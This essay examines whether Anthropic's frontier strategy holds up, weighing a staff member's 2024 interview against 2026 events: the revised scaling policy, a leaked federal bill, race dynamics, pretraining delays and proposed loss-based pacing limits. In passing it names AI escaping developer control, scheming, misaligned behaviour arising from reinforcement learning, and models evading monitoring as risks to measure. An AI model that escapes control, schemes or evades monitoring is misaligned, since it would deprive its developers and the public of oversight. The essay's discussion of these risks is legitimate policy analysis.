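A lab's example can also lead rivals to weaken their commitments. Williams and Freund worry that companies which copied the RSP will now weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across the industry, which is hard to call a race to the top. Part of the retreat concerned military work, which had been broadly off limits for years before companies including Anthropic, OpenAI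 and Google took it up. The timing doesn't show that version 3 caused any of this.

### The draft bill

Joseph expected a frontier lab to help make good regulation. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

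It does contain something Joseph wanted. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would examine the labs and their models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay them, as companies pay their accountants, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

The 2024 RSP required precautions while a model was still well short of being dangerous. The word "imminent" in the draft bill leaves no comparable margin for blocking a model. Anthropic found that its own tests couldn't settle whether the biological risk from its models was high, and an evaluator would find it even harder to prove that a disaster was about to happen.

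Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He argues that the draft might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He writes that Anthropic has said for years that leading in AI would give it the influence in Washington to push for adequate rules. To Hashim, the draft looks like business interests winning out.

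An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the backlash, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic has the access to lawmakers that Joseph's argument requires. But that access helps safety only if the company asks for more than Congress would otherwise have passed, and here it seems to have asked for less.

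### Who can hold Anthropic to its word?

Part of Joseph's answer in 2024 was the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors and would eventually elect most of them. Wiblin was wary because OpenAI's board had also seemed powerful but had lost when its power was tested. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays harsher claims that the board and the Trust are weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. The post also accuses Anthropic of hiding clauses in severance agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it. Version 3 rules out such clauses where they would discourage anyone from raising safety concerns. It also requires the board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers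 already create.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' charges that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while promoting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week.

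The statement's signatories accuse Anthropic of "quietly" weakening its pledges. That is unfair in the case of version 3, because the company announced the change publicly and explained which parts of its plan had failed. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. But Joseph wanted other labs to see Anthropic as proof that a company can be careful and still compete, and that is harder when prominent safety researchers publicly deny that it is careful.

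Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after Coxon's resignation. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and reports the spokesperson's claim that it has always been open about the risks. That may well be true, but the RSP that Joseph defended in 2024 made a stronger promise, to keep the risks from Anthropic's models acceptable whatever other companies did.

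## Does Anthropic speed up the race, and would stopping help?

Early in the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Joseph whether a model that keeps up with the best from OpenAI and DeepMind pushes those companies to release sooner and test less. Joseph said there is "definitely an impact here" but that he didn't know how large it is. Before ChatGPT, he said, many researchers could see how powerful the technology was, but the rest of the world hadn't noticed, so there was less commercial pressure. Since then the pressure had been heavy anyway, and he wasn't sure how much Anthropic added.

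Near the end, Wiblin summed this up as the view that the effect isn't zero but Anthropic is "a drop in the bucket". Joseph called the summary "pretty accurate".

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when Anthropic was almost two years old. So the pressure Joseph treats as background built up while Anthropic was already operating. Anthropic may have helped create it, a possibility he didn't discuss.

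### His two tests

Joseph suggested imagining that everyone at Anthropic disappeared, or that the company dissolved and its staff went to work for its rivals. He guessed that the other companies would not all slow down and become much more cautious. He said that if he expected them to, he would think Anthropic was "probably doing something wrong".

If Anthropic dissolved, its rivals would gain hundreds of experienced people. Joseph had said that a lack of people and time limited progress at Anthropic, so AI might then advance about as fast as before. If the staff disappeared instead, the rivals would gain nobody and would have one less competitor to worry about. Joseph's guess is more likely to be right if Anthropic dissolved, which is also the more realistic case, but imagining that the staff disappeared is a better way to measure how much Anthropic adds to the race.

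By his standard, Anthropic's absence could matter even if it didn't make rivals much more cautious. If they merely took three months longer to reach the same point, safety researchers everywhere would have three more months.

A bigger problem is that both scenarios start from the present. Removing Anthropic today wouldn't undo any acceleration it has already caused, because its rivals would keep the money they have raised and the methods they have learned. A company could speed up the race a great deal and still pass this test afterwards. The test helps with deciding whether Anthropic should carry on, but not with judging whether starting it was a good idea or whether worried people should start another such company.

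Joseph's other test is for someone deciding whether to join Anthropic. A new employee can't choose whether the company exists and can only make its models a bit better, so Joseph would ask whether the world would be on a better path if Anthropic had better models, and on a worse one if its models were significantly worse. One could ask, for example, what would have happened if Anthropic hadn't released Claude 3. This is the right question for a job applicant, but it is hard to answer because it requires knowing whether Anthropic's models do more good than harm. Joseph admitted that nobody can really add up the research, the policy work and the help to users and then subtract the harms, but he thought people could do it roughly in their heads.

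### What the sum looks like

His case depends on Anthropic reducing the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds by speeding up AGI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each month sooner that AGI arrives adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, because there is less time to prepare. If Anthropic's existence brings AGI forward by four months, it adds 2 points. Its research, example and influence on the law must then cut the risk by more than 2 points, or the world would be safer without it. If Anthropic really has little effect on the race and brings AGI forward by only half a month, a cut of more than 0.25 points would be enough.

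The calculation changes if most of the damage has already happened. Suppose three of the four months cannot be recovered. Closing Anthropic now would then save at most one month, or 0.5 points, so keeping it open would be justified if its future work cut the risk by even slightly more than that. Someone could consistently believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would be a mistake too.

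Nobody has measured the time lost or the risk removed. Joseph's confidence depends on the time lost being small, which was easier to believe in May 2024 than it is now.

### How Anthropic has grown

When Joseph gave the interview, he called Anthropic "pretty small", and it had recently run out of desks. Two years later, according to Quartz, it was discussing a $30 billion fundraising round that would value it at $900 billion, above OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Rivals can hardly ignore a competitor of that size, and the money can buy a lot of compute, though a high valuation doesn't prove that a company speeds up its rivals.

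Joseph's own team has also taken on work that could speed up the race more directly. Fortune (2026) confirms that the team includes Karpathy's new group, which is to use Claude to accelerate pretraining research. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) describes such work as increasingly important while AI companies race to automate parts of AI development. This is an early form of the recursive self-improvement that frightened Joseph at OpenAI. If it succeeds, rivals will have a strong reason to do the same with their own models.

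Anthropic's chief executive now concedes more than Joseph did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that a leading company can pull the others more strongly towards safer practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and gives recruitment as one example. When someone accepts a job because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

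This is his account of his own company, though the mechanism is believable. He also says that it works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he argues that Anthropic's racing draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He considers the best of those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race to superintelligence, especially when a company could set the same example from second place.

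### Whether to take the job

Mowshowitz's original objection, in an interview with Wiblin earlier in 2024, was about individual careers. Wiblin had offered the usual defences of capabilities jobs, that people gain skills they can later use for safety and that insiders can influence a company's culture, but neither convinced Mowshowitz. Wiblin described him as preferring hard constraints to trust in any particular people or organisations, including ones he likes. Wiblin supposed that Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to Anthropic than to any other AI company, but that wouldn't make its capabilities jobs an exception.

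Wiblin also imagined Mowshowitz's response to the argument that safety researchers need frontier models. Mowshowitz might say that building them is perhaps the best anyone can do under competitive pressure, but that it would be much better if companies coordinated to buy more time. Joseph replied that people sometimes ask what would be ideal if everyone thought as they do, but "that's just not how the world works". He said a person controls their own actions and may influence a few others, and has to choose on the assumption that the rest of the world will do more or less what it was going to do.

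This is sensible advice for one person, but it fits badly with Joseph's hopes for Anthropic. He expects the company's example to change how its rivals behave. If it can make them more careful, it can presumably also make them faster, so he can't assume that Anthropic influences them when he weighs the benefits but not when he weighs the harms. He could answer that the rivals were already moving nearly as fast as they could but were much less careful than they could be. That may have been true in 2024, but he would need to provide evidence for it.

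Joseph warned people considering such jobs that they risk speeding up AI and might in some sense be creating something really dangerous. He advised them to think through to the moment when someone trains AGI and ask how their work will have affected it. He also told them to ask the lab's staff how capabilities work leads to a better outcome, to study the lab's governance and track record to judge whether it will still be following that plan in five years, and to keep reconsidering after that. Anthropic has since ended its promise to pause, and someone who follows this advice today has to count that against the company.

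Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy in 2025 after nearly seven years there, during which he wrote about AI systems that seek power or scheme. He had thought hard about how AI could go wrong and still chose to work at Anthropic. But his job designing Claude's character is quite different from Joseph's work, and Mowshowitz's objection to capabilities jobs doesn't obviously apply to it.

Shaya Zarkesh, by contrast, quit Anthropic in about August 2026, partly from doubt that the world was better off because the company existed. Zarkesh had joined in October 2024, done research on reinforcement learning and risen to lead a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its alignment research, its openness about risks and its recent sacrifices. But Zarkesh argues that it has "significantly accelerated the AI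 race" by pushing the frontier forward itself, by helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Joseph's interview contains signs of the earlier change. One person who answered Wiblin on Twitter complained that Anthropic hadn't kept to less formal commitments not to push the frontier forward, and Joseph described Claude 3 as slightly better than GPT-4.

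The letter's most interesting argument is that Anthropic has a motive to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because it justifies its speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. The more its staff trust OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. Zarkesh believes that this distrust of China and other companies has hampered cooperation. If so, the distrust also weakens Joseph's first test, which relies on an Anthropic manager's guess about how his rivals would behave without Anthropic.

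Zarkesh doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race, and people who have quit have a motive to believe that leaving was right. The letter doesn't call for Anthropic to close, and says the company is in an extraordinary position to do good if it can bring itself to trust its competitors.

### Why Joseph wouldn't stop first

Joseph argued that most developers would refuse to pause, because in 2024 AI products had obvious benefits, while the catastrophic risks weren't obvious and probably weren't immediate. Only the most worried and careful developers would stop, and the others would carry on without them, a problem he called "adverse selection". He could still see why people wanted a pause, and said that training dangerous models while worrying about them does look odd.

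Joseph thought the time for a pause might come later. A company would have to show that its model had catastrophically dangerous abilities. It would describe everything it had done to make the model safe, show tests in which those efforts failed, and recommend that everyone else stop until they had solved the problem too. He expected this case to be far more convincing, and to bring about a pause when it would be most valuable.

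Joseph is probably right that a company that simply stopped in 2024 would have achieved little. But his plan for later depends on clear evidence arriving in time, and Anthropic has since found that its biology tests couldn't establish how dangerous its models were. He also left out some options, such as companies slowing down together or one company slowing down a little without leaving the race.

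In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, that is, to deliberately slow it across all the leading developers. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They agree with Joseph that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Joseph advised people to take the behaviour of others as given, but the signatories want to change it. They are asking only for the ability to slow down, and don't ask anyone to do so yet.

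### Six weeks, or three days

Four months later, Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Both changes affected pretraining, Joseph's part of the company.

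No safety incident prompted Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, so the company didn't wait for the kind of proof Joseph wanted before pausing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week delay may matter substantially for Anthropic's position, but it seems to give the world very little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in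 November. At the invented rate of 0.5 points a month, three days would equal 0.05 points.

Lifland has more hope for waiting periods, in which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The group predicts that such a wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay it by about two months. The group stresses that these forecasts are very uncertain. The law would directly affect Karpathy's group, whose purpose is to use Claude to improve the next Claude.

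Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would give the US more time and show China that it was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Because the pause is meant to start a negotiation, the plan partly addresses Joseph's worry that only careful developers will stop.

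Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The underlying disagreement is about how long safety will take. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and that an international agreement is therefore probably necessary. Amodei seems to think that careful companies and a slowdown in the US could be enough.

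### A limit for everyone

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a way for companies to slow down without any of them having to go first. He published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the number that teams like Joseph's work to lower, going back to GPT-3.5. As Kaplan describes the plan, each lab could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. A careful company wouldn't fall behind others that observed the limits, but it could still fall behind any that refused.

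OpenAI gave something up by publishing the figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Zarkesh called the disclosure a "true olive branch", but noted that OpenAI might also expect to benefit from this kind of limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But he had three objections to relying on loss, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out:

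- Loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
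- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* quantifies the first objection. Among open models trained to reason, ability at the same perplexity still rose over time, at 52% of the rate for the best open models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they would, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other kinds of training. Even so, a cap that nearly halved the pace would gain far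 more time than Anthropic's six-week delay.

Zarkesh had warned that there would be "perfectly reasonable arguments" against almost any pacing mechanism, and that Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. Kaplan's arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic returned OpenAI's gesture by publishing the loss curve. We will know better whether Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead when it has to accept or refuse a limit that would hold back its next model.
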